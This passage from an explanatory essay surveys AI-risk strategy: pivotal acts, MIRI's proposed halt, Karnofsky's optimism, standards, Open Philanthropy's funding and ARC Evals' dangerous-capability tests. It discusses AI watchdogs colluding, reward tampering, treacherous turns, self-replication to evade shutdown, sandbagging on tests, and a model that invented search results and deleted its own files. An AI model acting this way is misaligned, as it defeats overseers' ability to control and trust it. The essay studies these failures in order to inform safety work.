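If such a campaign worked, it could have much the same effects as a pivotal act. It might even count as one under the broad definition that people used when discussing *Pivotal acts means something specific*, which covers any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, whoever takes it. They added that a delay of a few years would qualify only as part of a plan for using the time. Critch, however, objects to a single institution imposing the change, so who acts matters a great deal to him.

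In Karnofsky's version, governments act, and they can refuse the company's advice. This is a check on a company that overestimates its own safety or its rivals' recklessness. The check is weaker if the government depends on the company for both the evidence of danger and the weapons, because it may then be unable to judge independently whether the company is right. The agency could help by assessing the evidence itself.

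Legitimacy is a harder question. Karnofsky assumed that the agency's power would come mainly from its reputation for sound, well-argued recommendations, which governments would follow by default. This might give a joint decision some authority among countries that respected the agency, but it would mean little to a country that didn't and whose data centers were under attack. That country might retaliate just as it would against a company, and a military response from a nuclear power could itself be catastrophic.

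Karnofsky would also turn to force only if other measures weren't enough, while Yudkowsky thought from the start that whoever built powerful AI first would have to do something drastic. More importantly, governments could act before anyone had safe and powerful AI. Yudkowsky thought a pivotal act required dangerous AI because people couldn't carry one out without it. But governments already know how to close a data center or restrict chip sales, and mainly lack the will to do so everywhere. Evidence of danger might change their minds, and nobody would have to trust a superhuman system's plan.

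Critch's warning about intentions applies here too, since a country that expects an attack on its AI projects may hide them or speed them up. Governments can reduce this risk by stating publicly which projects they would stop and applying the same rule to their own projects. A country would then know how to avoid an attack, which it couldn't learn from a company's private plan.

### MIRI's turn to an international halt

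Yudkowsky answered such hopes in 2022 by arguing that governments and companies would do too little. In *AGI Ruin*, he claimed that holding back only delays the problem unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth. A treaty that covered only the leading companies would not meet this condition, nor would one that limited chips but let algorithms keep improving.

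MIRI later made that exception its goal. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. MIRI came to favor an internationally coordinated halt, and wanted governments to first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work.

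A pivotal act requires an aligned AI, and *AGI Ruin* had argued that nobody was on course to align one in time. For someone who believes this, a halt can be the best remaining option even if it is unlikely to happen, so MIRI could support one without having become confident in governments.

The change brought MIRI closer to Karnofsky on who should use force, but they still disagreed about when. MIRI wanted governments to halt the work before anyone could build a system that might take over, while Karnofsky kept suppression in reserve. Waiting gives researchers time to find evidence that might persuade governments, and it may avoid an unnecessary conflict. But more groups may become able to build dangerous AI in the meantime, which would make a halt harder to enforce.

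## Success without dignity: the argument that partial measures count

MIRI wanted a complete halt because it expected lesser measures to fail. Karnofsky thought lesser measures might be enough, and that humanity could survive by luck even if it handled AI carelessly. He was replying to an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky called survival unattainable and urged people to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity" instead.

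### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky's advice was less resigned than it sounds, because he measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 10% chance is 1 to 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If the log-odds are *x*, the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The graph of this function is an S-shaped logistic curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

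Yudkowsky assumed that good work adds to the log-odds rather than to the probability. Adding one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the effect on the probability depends on the starting point.

| Chance of success before | Chance after adding one unit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.25% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

An earlier dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, applies the curve to a startup that builds trading drones and plans to think about security later. An investor hopes that advice could raise the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10%. A security expert answers that the odds against the project may be 1,000,000 to 1, and that good advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to 1, a chance of success that still rounds to 0.0%. Looking for ways to reach 30% or 80% would make sense if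 the project were sound enough to have a 15% chance.

The curve doesn't show where humanity is on it. Small gains are still worthwhile, since even a fraction of a percentage point can be equivalent to millions of lives. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep working for such gains, so he and Karnofsky agreed that they matter. They disagreed about how likely success already was, and about which measures would improve the odds at all. Yudkowsky thought that if a scheme for a complicated, untested field looked 40% likely to work, its real chance was zero. He also warned against planning around a convenient but unlikely assumption, because people who make one soon make several and end up planning for a world they don't live in.

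### How a careless world might get through

In his reply, *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky gave a better than 10% chance of avoiding takeover, assuming that the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. He argued that takeover is a fairly specific event, so the burden of proof is on people who consider it nearly certain. Yudkowsky had warned against assuming good luck, but Karnofsky was estimating how likely it was.

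On his account, developers first have to build safe AI of roughly human ability. He thought this might be trivially easy or extremely hard, depending on how accurately people score a system's work and whether they approve each step or only the final result. The difficulty also depends on whether training more naturally teaches a system to do what its supervisors hope for or whatever scores well, and on whether capable systems tend to form ambitious goals.

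In early 2023, the best models had learned mostly by predicting text, with only a little reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Karnofsky found this encouraging because such models might pick up human concepts, including the idea of doing what a supervisor wants, and would have few opportunities to learn that deception is rewarded. He guessed that later training would be less favorable.

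He also described some basic countermeasures that needed no new breakthrough but did need luck.

| Countermeasure | How it works | The luck it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI watchdogs | Developers train some systems to argue that others are dangerous, and check a random sample of the arguments in depth | Systems of human ability are good at finding flaws in systems like themselves, and don't collude |
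| Intense red-teaming | Developers look for inputs that provoke bad behavior and train it away, perhaps by simulating situations they can't create | The simulation is feasible, and companies pay for it, if only because they fear lawsuits |
| Training on internal states | Developers reward or penalize what happens inside the network, for instance to discourage dishonesty | Somebody finds a workable method, and the systems can't learn to disguise their internal states |

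Karnofsky expected all of these measures to work less well on more advanced systems. At best, they could give people a period with safe, roughly human-level AI, and people would have to use that time to prepare for what came next.

AI could do a great deal of safety research in this period, but it could also speed up work on more dangerous systems. Karnofsky pointed out that safety research wouldn't have to keep pace indefinitely, because one cheap alignment method that works at any scale might be enough. The decisive demonstration of danger and the advances in computer security that he preferred to pivotal acts could also be enough. If aligned systems then outnumbered misaligned ones, people could use them to enforce standards and keep the misaligned ones rare. He admitted that an outnumbered system might still cause a catastrophe, but thought people should be optimistic by default at that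 point.

### Objections to the argument

Karnofsky considered three reasons why this path might be closed, and put each below 50%.

- **Fast takeoff:** AI might far surpass its supervisors before anyone has safe systems of human ability. Karnofsky thought there might be only months between human-level AI and something far stronger, but that months might be enough. Much would depend on whether AI research first produced more AI workers or more capable ones. He considered the second more dangerous and more likely.
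- **Ambitious aims:** It might be very hard to build even human-level AI without giving it ambitious, misaligned goals. He found this plausible, but not as the default.
- **Offense beats defense:** A few misaligned systems might be able to destroy a world full of aligned ones. He replied that people willing to cause mass destruction at their own expense do occasionally appear, and have not managed anything on that scale by themselves. He also thought a misaligned system was less likely to attack if it expected to lose in the end.

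Someone who accepts these estimates could find each argument for doom unconvincing on its own and still conclude that doom is likely. If the three problems were independent and each had a probability just under 50%, the chance of avoiding all three would be only a little above 12.5%. The chance of survival could be higher, since any of the problems might arise without leading to takeover.

One commenter doubted that luck was a strong default, because the inventors of revolutionary technologies, such as social media, processed food and online dating, have rarely shown much foresight about their effects. The commenter argued that humanity has never really controlled technological progress, so a good future would require a radical improvement. These examples make it look likely that the mess will continue, but none of these technologies took control away from people, and Karnofsky's claim was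 only about avoiding takeover.

Another commenter, who had published a paper on the subject, challenged the hope that AI would naturally learn what its supervisors intended. The commenter argued that an advanced system would be unsure what earns it reward and would test its guesses. Even if "do what the supervisor hopes" seemed the likeliest answer, the system could easily check whether tampering with the reward signal worked better, and if it planned far ahead, it could gain a lot by finding out. The commenter expected exceptions in cases like chess, where the intended explanation of the reward is so much simpler that the alternative isn't worth testing. The argument depends on the system pursuing reward, which is disputed, but it shows that a system could understand people's intentions well and still not follow them.

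In later comments, an optimist argued that AI had learned human values from data more easily than people once expected, so developers could instill them before a system became able to deceive anyone. The reply was that a model can know in great detail what makes people happy without caring about it, and that autocrats have usually treated their subjects badly despite being human and understanding human values.

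### The discussion with Nate Soares

Nate Soares of MIRI had already pressed Karnofsky on ambitious aims. Their exchange began with *Truth and Advantage*, Soares's notes on a draft of another Karnofsky essay, and continued over Slack in late 2022. Karnofsky (2023) summarized the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Soares reviewed.

They agreed that a powerful AI is dangerous if it pursues goals that help with almost any plan, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, and doesn't reliably avoid obviously terrible actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that pushing AI to do ever more creative work and judging it by results would probably produce such a system. They disagreed about whether a gentler method could produce AI that was safe and still good enough to advance alignment research.

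Karnofsky proposed a deliberately simple plan. Developers would train a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text, then use around ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it imitate a particular alignment researcher, called Alice. Because Alice is safe, a perfect imitation of her would be safe too.

Soares expected an imperfect imitation to be either useless or dangerous. To continue Alice's work beyond anything in its training data, the model would need her general habits of asking what she is really trying to achieve, acquiring what might be useful and removing obstacles. It could learn these from many examples, because people display them constantly. Her decency is harder to infer. Alice doesn't murder strangers for research money, but she would also refrain if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, since she would probably be caught. Her behavior therefore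 fits many possible goals. Soares thought that as the model reflected on its aims in unfamiliar situations, it would keep more of its skill at getting things done than of its restraint.

Karnofsky thought useful research might need much less reflection than this, and that an AI could do it while remaining "dumb in many ways". He also suspected that a realistic amount of training could teach a system to avoid egregious acts.

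He proposed judging the stakes by the Alice method's chance of producing safe and powerful AI. If it was at least 20%, simply getting lucky was a real possibility, because more realistic methods shared the Alice method's main features. If it was 10% or less, people would need large advances in safety. Soares was about 85% confident in his view, and Karnofsky could imagine reaching 70% confidence in it after much more thought. Even Soares's figure leaves some room for luck on this question. He said his near-certainty of doom came from elsewhere, because he thought this was one of many separate ways to fail.

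A commenter on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* gave Soares's argument much less weight but still called Karnofsky's method "pretty doomed", for the same reason. A later reviewer found neither case decisive, but thought Karnofsky's hope depended on a narrow range in which the imitation is good enough to be useful but too poor to be dangerous. The reviewer also questioned whether so little reinforcement learning would be enough, since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had recently succeeded by relying on much more of it. Karnofsky's guess that training would become less favorable seems to have been right.

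The two men named evidence that might change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if AI became the main contributor to alignment papers as good as the weaker ones on a list of respected papers. The AI would have to be trained much as it was in 2023 and still seem silly in other ways. Karnofsky himself would reconsider if AI often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares doubted such evidence would be clear, because he thought much of what people called alignment research was hopeless.

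The agents that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 did useful alignment work without any reported attempt to take power, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's view. But they corrected known faults, and the test requires research that goes beyond the current frontier. Soares's argument applies mainly to that kind of research.

### Karnofsky's odds in 2025

80,000 Hours reports that by July 2025, Karnofsky gave about a 50% chance that things would go well even if humanity stayed reckless. He may not have changed his mind, since his earlier figure of 10% was a lower bound and referred only to avoiding takeover. He thought a few months with human-level AI could provide millions of person-years of work, and that the side with 90% of the resources has usually won.

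In the same interview, however, he described how a treacherous turn could defeat this plan, if a misaligned AI did nothing wrong until people had put it in charge of almost everything. Developers would get the millions of person-years of work but very little evidence that they were in danger.

### What leaky safeguards are worth

Karnofsky expected society to handle AI badly, with standards that companies can game, imperfect security and reckless people inside even the best companies. He compared such measures to a bednet full of holes, which may still prevent malaria. He thought most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, look like "dumpster fires" from close up.

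The comparison with mosquito nets is weaker for a system that looks for holes, as computer intruders do and mosquitoes don't. The security expert in MIRI's dialogue also says that nobody can add security to a finished product. Imperfect safeguards are therefore most useful against accidents, careless users and AI systems that can't yet plan around them.

The value of partial measures also depends on how the possible failures combine. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a "Swiss cheese" model by Cappelen and colleagues, in which a catastrophe happens only if four layers of protection all fail. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity may ban the research, the systems' own goals may keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer has an 80% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed,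 the risk of catastrophe is 41%. Improving a single layer so that it fails 60% of the time cuts the risk to 31%.

In Soares's model, people survive only if they get past every obstacle. With four obstacles and the same 80% chance of failing at each, the chance of survival is 0.16%, and the same improvement raises it to 0.32%. That is a gain of about a sixth of a percentage point, compared with ten points in the other model. Much of the argument about partial measures is about which model is closer to the truth, and observing how well any one safeguard works won't settle that.

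Karnofsky later told Wiblin that the goal should be to make the situation better, even if nobody could make it good. His example was Open Philanthropy's campaign for cage-free eggs, in which companies made pledges because pledges were cheap and protesters were bad publicity. He put compliance at about 50%, perhaps more, and still thought the campaign might be the foundation's most successful program. But many hens benefit if half the companies keep such a promise, whereas if half of all AI companies adopt a safeguard, the rest may still cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Partial adoption of an AI safeguard therefore helps only to the extent that it makes a catastrophe less likely.

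People can support testing models for dangerous abilities without sharing Karnofsky's optimism. Someone who expects almost any powerful AI to be fatal could want tests as evidence for a halt, and someone who thinks the danger is small could want them as an inexpensive precaution. Both need somebody to act on the results. In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky imagined a researcher who warns managers that their system may be planning to deceive them. In this scenario, nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't, competitors are close behind, and the managers carry on.

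The premise matters much more for the rule that development may continue while safeguards keep pace. If imperfect safeguards barely reduce the risk, the rule lets companies continue with very little protection. An imperfect safeguard can even increase the risk by making companies more willing to deploy. Suppose that without a safeguard, a company would deploy a system 30% of the time, and deployment would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of 3%. If a safeguard halves the risk of deployment but persuades the company to deploy every time, the total rises to 5%. To avoid this, a policy has to limit the risk that remains once the safeguard is in place, which is harder to measure than whether the company has adopted it.

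## Standards and monitoring in philanthropic plans

Somebody has to write such a policy, check that companies follow it, and step in when they don't. In his September 2022 essay on the deployment problem, Karnofsky gave this work to a fictional International AI Agency (IAIA), modeled in name on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. IAIA would track transformative AI projects, encourage good safety and security practices, and censure or shut down projects that looked dangerous.

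Karnofsky left open whether IAIA would be a private nonprofit, a treaty agency or something in between. A nonprofit could monitor only companies that agreed to be monitored, but it might have some leverage if, for example, cloud providers gave priority to developers it endorsed. He also speculated about AI chips that would let outsiders monitor their use or even shut them down. Developers could then give each other access, much as members of the Treaty on Open Skies allow surveillance flights over their territory.

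IAIA would rely mostly on its reputation for good advice, though Congress might authorize the president in advance to act on its formal recommendations. In a footnote, Karnofsky wrote that he generally pictured a flexible agency, without formal rules under which a verifiable event would trigger a prearranged action. The program that emerged a year later depends on such rules.

Trust probably explains the difference. Karnofsky assumed that IAIA was competent and well-intentioned, so it didn't need fixed rules to constrain it. No such agency existed in 2023, and companies were going to apply the rules to themselves. Outsiders can check a specific promise more easily than a company's judgment, although a fixed rule may miss a danger that nobody anticipated.

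### From tests to regulation

In his minefield essay of December 2022, Karnofsky described a plan that could begin without a regulatory agency. People would develop reasonable tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous, and the leading companies would promise not to build or deploy a system that the tests found dangerous. He cited Google's 2018 promise not to design AI for weapons as a precedent, and thought such a promise would be hard to break even if some people at the company wanted to. New companies would then feel soft pressure to do the same, because refusing would put off employees and investors. Eventually, governments would write the same principles into regulations and enforceable treaties. They could also look for projects that used huge amounts of computing power without explaining their safety practices, and stop them with anything from sanctions to military attacks.

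| Step in the 2022 essay | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|
| People develop tests for danger | ARC Evals tested early versions of GPT-4, but good tests remained scarce |
| Leading companies make promises based on the tests | Seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July; Anthropic published its scaling policy in September |
| New companies feel pressure to follow | Governments applied much of the visible pressure |
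| Regulations and treaties adopt the same principles | President Biden issued an executive order in October; no treaty followed that year |

Much of this resembles what Karnofsky described, but the steps overlapped. Companies had already begun making promises by November 2023, when Open Philanthropy said that almost no existing benchmarks were designed to measure progress toward extreme capabilities.

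Governments also acted before the industry had a settled practice for them to copy. When the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced plans for an AI summit in June 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed a statement about the risk of extinction. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as in a state of panic. By October, Sunak was asking other countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, 2023). In Washington, according to the Manhattan Institute, four senators hosted nine "AI Insight" forums late that year, in addition to Biden's order. Alarm after the release of ChatGPT seems to explain this speed better than the gradual pressure Karnofsky had expected.

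### Karnofsky's playbook

Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy in March 2023 to explore working directly on AI safety, starting with standards. He said some AI companies had significant interest in regulating themselves through standards. In July, Open Philanthropy announced that he would step down as co-chief executive and work only on AI.

Holden Karnofsky's June 2023 playbook for reducing AI risk puts standards and monitoring alongside alignment research, information security and support for a successful but careful AI company. He preferred "playbook" because the word "plan" suggested to him that people will fail unless several unlikely things go right. He thought each measure would help a little if it went slightly well and a lot if it went very well, even if people neglected the others.

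The big success for alignment research would be the cheap, scalable method Karnofsky had described in *Success without dignity*, though he thought it unlikely to come soon. Better security might make a powerful model take months to steal. A careful company could pay for safety research and develop practices that others copied, and a lead of several months would let it use its AI to work on alignment.

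He considered supporting a company the riskiest of the four. Its leaders can always argue that they have to hurry now to stay relevant and do good later, and outsiders can't reliably tell whether to trust them. He disclosed that his wife owned significant equity in OpenAI and Anthropic.

For standards, he imagined a crude voluntary rule for any model that seems able to replicate on its own. With access to its own weights (the file containing the trained model), such a model could plausibly make thousands of copies of itself, with tens of millions of dollars at their disposal, and survive an attempt by a few private companies to shut it down. A developer that found this ability in a model could not deploy it or train a much larger one without strong assurances. Reputable outsiders would have to try to break into the developer's systems, and the developer would have to explain publicly why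 it believed the model was aligned and allow time for comments.

Unlike IAIA, this rule fixes the trigger and the consequence in advance. A company could still get around it by choosing a lenient auditor, or abandon it and only have to disclose that. Karnofsky thought that even with these loopholes, bad publicity and unhappy employees would make unsafe models more trouble to release, giving companies a reason to invest in alignment. The rule would also create a large financial reward for anyone who found a convincing way to make a model safe.

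If standards succeeded on a larger scale, a community of people would design tests and audit companies. Karnofsky expected governments to hire from this community and copy its methods. He suggested that governments might then give authorized auditors a lot of discretion to declare systems unsafe, which would bring back some of the judgment he had wanted IAIA to exercise. The United States might also enforce the standards abroad without a treaty.

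Carl Shulman, in a comment Karnofsky included in a footnote, pointed out a limit to the strategy. Effective compute, which counts both computing power and better algorithms, was growing at least fourfold a year, so a developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources could become as dangerous within two years. By contrast, opponents of genetically modified crops have cut their use by more than half, and the countries that kept planting them didn't end up growing all the world's food a few years later. Shulman thought standards might gain researchers only 3, 6 or 12 months, which could still be enough to find a better solution.

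### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Early in 2023, Karnofsky had written that most ways for governments to get involved in AI made him nervous, because governments have more trouble than companies getting rid of rules that no longer make sense. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, was more willing to recommend laws. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published that April, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that the United States generally regulates too much, but that AI was different because half the experts who responded to a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome.

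Four of his ideas would give the government control over the most powerful models and the chips used to train them. The government would restrict exports of such models, require security features on advanced chips, track the chips and license large clusters of them, and license the development of frontier (most capable) models. He suggested defining frontier models by the computing power used to train them, for example the amount $1 billion could buy in 2023.

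The government would also require developers to meet strict security standards, undergo testing that involved an independent auditor, and report certain incidents. It would clarify their liability for harm and give them limited protection from antitrust law when they cooperated on safety. It would fund research on alignment, evaluation and defensive security, and require large computing clusters to have a way to shut down quickly.

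Several of these measures depend on others. If nobody tracks chips, for instance, a developer can avoid a licensing rule by training on undeclared ones. Muehlhauser didn't specify what a developer would have to do if a test found something dangerous, the question scaling policies were later meant to answer.

He left out new global institutions such as IAIA because he had not yet seen a proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective. He thought the United States should act first and then persuade other influential countries, as it had after restricting chip exports in October 2022. He also left out a national research cloud, which he guessed would enable more people to train dangerous models.

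Muehlhauser cautioned that the opinions were his own, that none of the ideas was original or ready to implement, and that any of them might do harm. He also sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. The economist Tyler Cowen, who reposted the list in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) on his blog Marginal Revolution, was most alarmed by the security features on chips. He feared "a complete surveillance society, at least as far as computers are concerned" and expected the rule to drive a lot of activity underground. How strong this objection is depends on which chips the rule covers. Muehlhauser had limited it to "cutting-edge" chips, but ordinary computers eventually gain the capabilities of today's best chips, so lawmakers would have to keep raising the threshold.

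### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported Open Philanthropy's grants to OpenAI and think tanks, and its funding for fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government. The other figures below come from Open Philanthropy's notices and three longer pages: Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, and Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* and *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*.

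| Date | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI, for work on AI safety | $30 million |
| By 2019, and 2021 | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million and $42 million |
| March and November 2022 | Alignment Research Center, general support | $265,000 and $1.25 million |
| 2022 | First group of Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million |
| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety, general support | $5.16 million |
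| April and May 2023 | RAND, for AI risks and biosecurity | $5.5 million and $10 million |
| From November 2023 | Benchmarks for AI agents | $25 million in total |
| From November 2023 | Studies and forecasts of AI's effects | $2 million in total |

CSET received about 64 times as much as the Alignment Research Center, which housed ARC Evals, so the size of a grant is a poor guide to its influence on testing. The large call for benchmarks came after Anthropic's first scaling policy, so it can't have led to that policy. Before then, the foundation's staff probably contributed more to that part of the program through advice than through money.

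In the benchmark call, Open Philanthropy asked for tests in which AI agents perform realistic tasks. The hardest tasks should take a human expert at least a few hours and be important enough that success would change a skeptic's mind. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, so that people would get a warning, but said it wasn't sure how to achieve this. It gave METR's tests as an example of eligible work. Cotra led the call, and the foundation disclosed that she was married to Christiano, who had founded the center where METR began.

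Tests of what agents can do may also help developers build better agents. Open Philanthropy had considered this risk and judged that the benefits outweighed it. One critic noted that at least two grants, including one of $1,045,620 to Princeton for a software-engineering benchmark, went to professors who were developing agents.

Funding later grew, and by 2025 Open Philanthropy had a nine-person AI governance team that aimed to give away more than $150 million a year. That year, its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered $200,000 to $5 million per project and named if-then commitments as one reason for needing better tests. A commenter replied that companies' safety frameworks were "safety-washing" and that better tests would only support ineffective governance. A staff member answered, without defending the frameworks, that companies were not the main audience for the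 results and that voluntary policies should not decide such questions in the long run.

### Criticism of the funder's influence

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for AI developers, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest, given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

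Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue any particular policy, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. However, an August 2022 document said it would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it also valued ideological diversity. Fortune (2023) called the influence covert, which is a slight overstatement because Horizon listed its fellows on its website. But a senator reading a fellow's advice could easily not have known about the funder's connections to AI companies.

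The critics also worried about what Congress would neglect. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress might give AI only one round of attention. A RAND spokesman answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks along with other effects.

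Muehlhauser's list partly supports the critics. His proposals on incident reporting and liability could help with present harms, but none of the twelve deals specifically with bias or privacy. He mentioned a law against training language models on copyrighted material under "fair use" only as a way to slow AI, and had not prioritized it. These choices reflect his priorities rather than an attempt to protect AI companies, since many of his other ideas would impose heavy costs on them.

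Raji thought licensing would entrench the leading companies because few others could comply. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the rules would burden only developers of the most powerful models, which would help smaller competitors. They could both be right about different competitors, since under a threshold like Muehlhauser's $1 billion, a small start-up would need no license, but a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would have to pay for compliance before it had OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to require licenses, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said licensing looked like "picking winners".

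Levine rejected the idea that money motivated the foundation or its grantees. Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic, promised to put any returns into philanthropy. That answers the suspicion of personal profit, but people can be biased toward a company they believe in even if they own no shares.

The evidence of influence is strongest for RAND. In April 2023, its researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked this because the draft wasn't final, and that funders had no influence on its recommendations. In September, Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risk. Senator Mitt Romney said that such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already frightened. In April 2024, he and several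 colleagues released a framework for extreme AI risks.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action expected from the White House the following week. This is good evidence that officials used RAND's work, though a think tank's president has reasons to emphasize its influence, and the remark doesn't show which provisions the work affected.

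Karnofsky had openly hoped that governments would hire people who worked on AI standards and copy their methods. Critics saw the same process as a small group gaining power without enough scrutiny. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Until then, offices without such experts had to accept outside help or go without expertise. Raji considered her side's network far less organized and far less well funded.

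In September 2023, the British government's AI taskforce announced four partner organizations. Three of them, including ARC Evals, had money from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable resources. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called the focus on existential risk a dangerous distraction from regulating current AI. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who identifies with the movement, said groups like his had been petitioning the government for years. He doubted they had become better at it and thought the government was listening because the world had got worse.

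## Dangerous-capability evaluations: the case made by ARC Evals

By the time the British taskforce named ARC Evals as a partner, the team had tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and its leader, Beth Barnes, had publicly explained the purpose of such tests. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in early 2023, Barnes (2023) worked backward from an existential catastrophe caused by AI and asked why anyone would have built the system responsible. She thought it unlikely that anyone would cause a catastrophe on purpose. More likely, the developer would wrongly believe the system was safe, or would know it was risky but go ahead because someone else was about to do something dangerous anyway.

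Barnes argued that a trustworthy test of a model's dangerous capabilities would keep people from honestly mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. If the test was also specific enough for companies to agree in advance on what they would do when a model reached a certain threshold, it would ease competitive pressure, because the agreement would bind their rivals too. She hoped this might give researchers about one more year, at a time when models were very capable, to study those models and use them to help with alignment.

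The argument about mistakes is stronger than the argument about pressure, because a test can correct one company's mistake even if no other company runs it. An agreement relieves the pressure only if it covers every rival the company is worried about, and Karnofsky later concluded that many of those rivals did not want to slow down.

### From a threat model to a threshold

Barnes's method starts with a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe and why people might wrongly have thought it safe. The evaluators then ask which abilities the system would need to cause it, and turn those abilities into tasks with a pass mark. If a model falls short of the mark, they can rule out that kind of catastrophe. They have to repeat the exercise for each generation of models, because a more capable model may be dangerous in ways its predecessor wasn't.

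Ordinary benchmarks usually start from questions that are easy to collect and mark. As Barnes told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), models often master these long before they can do the real work the questions are meant to represent. A medical exam, for example, predicts fairly well how a person will practice medicine, but is much less reliable for a model. She preferred to start with a long, realistic task that might cost thousands of dollars to run, and then look for shorter tasks that predicted the result. Each departure from real conditions makes an evaluation less informative, and some departures are unavoidable because evaluators can't let a model commit real crimes to test whether it can.

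Barnes had considered tests that were easier to run. In one, a model would try to talk a volunteer into handing over some of $100. This would produce a number, but nobody could say what number would indicate danger. Other researchers were asking models automatically generated questions about whether they would seek power or resist being shut down. Barnes thought the answers gave little evidence about whether current models were dangerous.

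### Why autonomous replication came first

A model would cross the first threshold if people could get it, with extra training if necessary, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world. ARC Evals later used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), which also covers coping with new obstacles.

Barnes chose this ability because many threat models include a stage in which an AI system spreads and becomes hard to shut down. That might happen after somebody steals or leaks the model's weights, or while the model is still on its developer's servers, if the developer has millions of customers and doesn't notice that one account is running an AI agent. She also expected replication to come before some of the more extreme dangers. A system that can repeatedly redesign itself should first be able to make one small change to its own program without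 breaking it.

At the time, models couldn't do even that. Barnes's team asked text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's most capable public models, to change the program that ran it so that the program would report how much more text the model could take in. The model divided the job sensibly and had a copy of itself search the code for the relevant lines. The search found nothing, but the copy reported matches and returned an invented summary of them. On other attempts the model stopped itself by deleting the files on its server. Barnes still found the result notable, because a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could replicate, and now she could list the steps at which it failed.

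She acknowledged that the threshold leaves out some dangers. A model that cannot manage a server might still help somebody build a biological weapon or push many users toward the same opinion. The risk of biological weapons, not replication, led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards in May 2025.

### Inability as the argument for safety

ARC Evals used "safety argument" to mean a simple case, testable by experiment, that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One example was "this AI model can't autonomously replicate." Barnes said this argument didn't depend on alignment. When her team asked existing models to take steps toward something dangerous, the models tried and failed, and that failure was her only reason for thinking them safe. Once a model could succeed, its developer would need a different argument, such as that strong security confined the model or that the model was reliably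 aligned.

A test of ability can mislead if the model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnes proposed to counter this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Training a model on examples of a task should bring out any ability it is hiding. To prevent this, the model would have to control how training changed its own network, and she thought only an extremely advanced system could do that. Evaluators could also test copies saved at intervals during training, and investigate if a skill appeared and then vanished.

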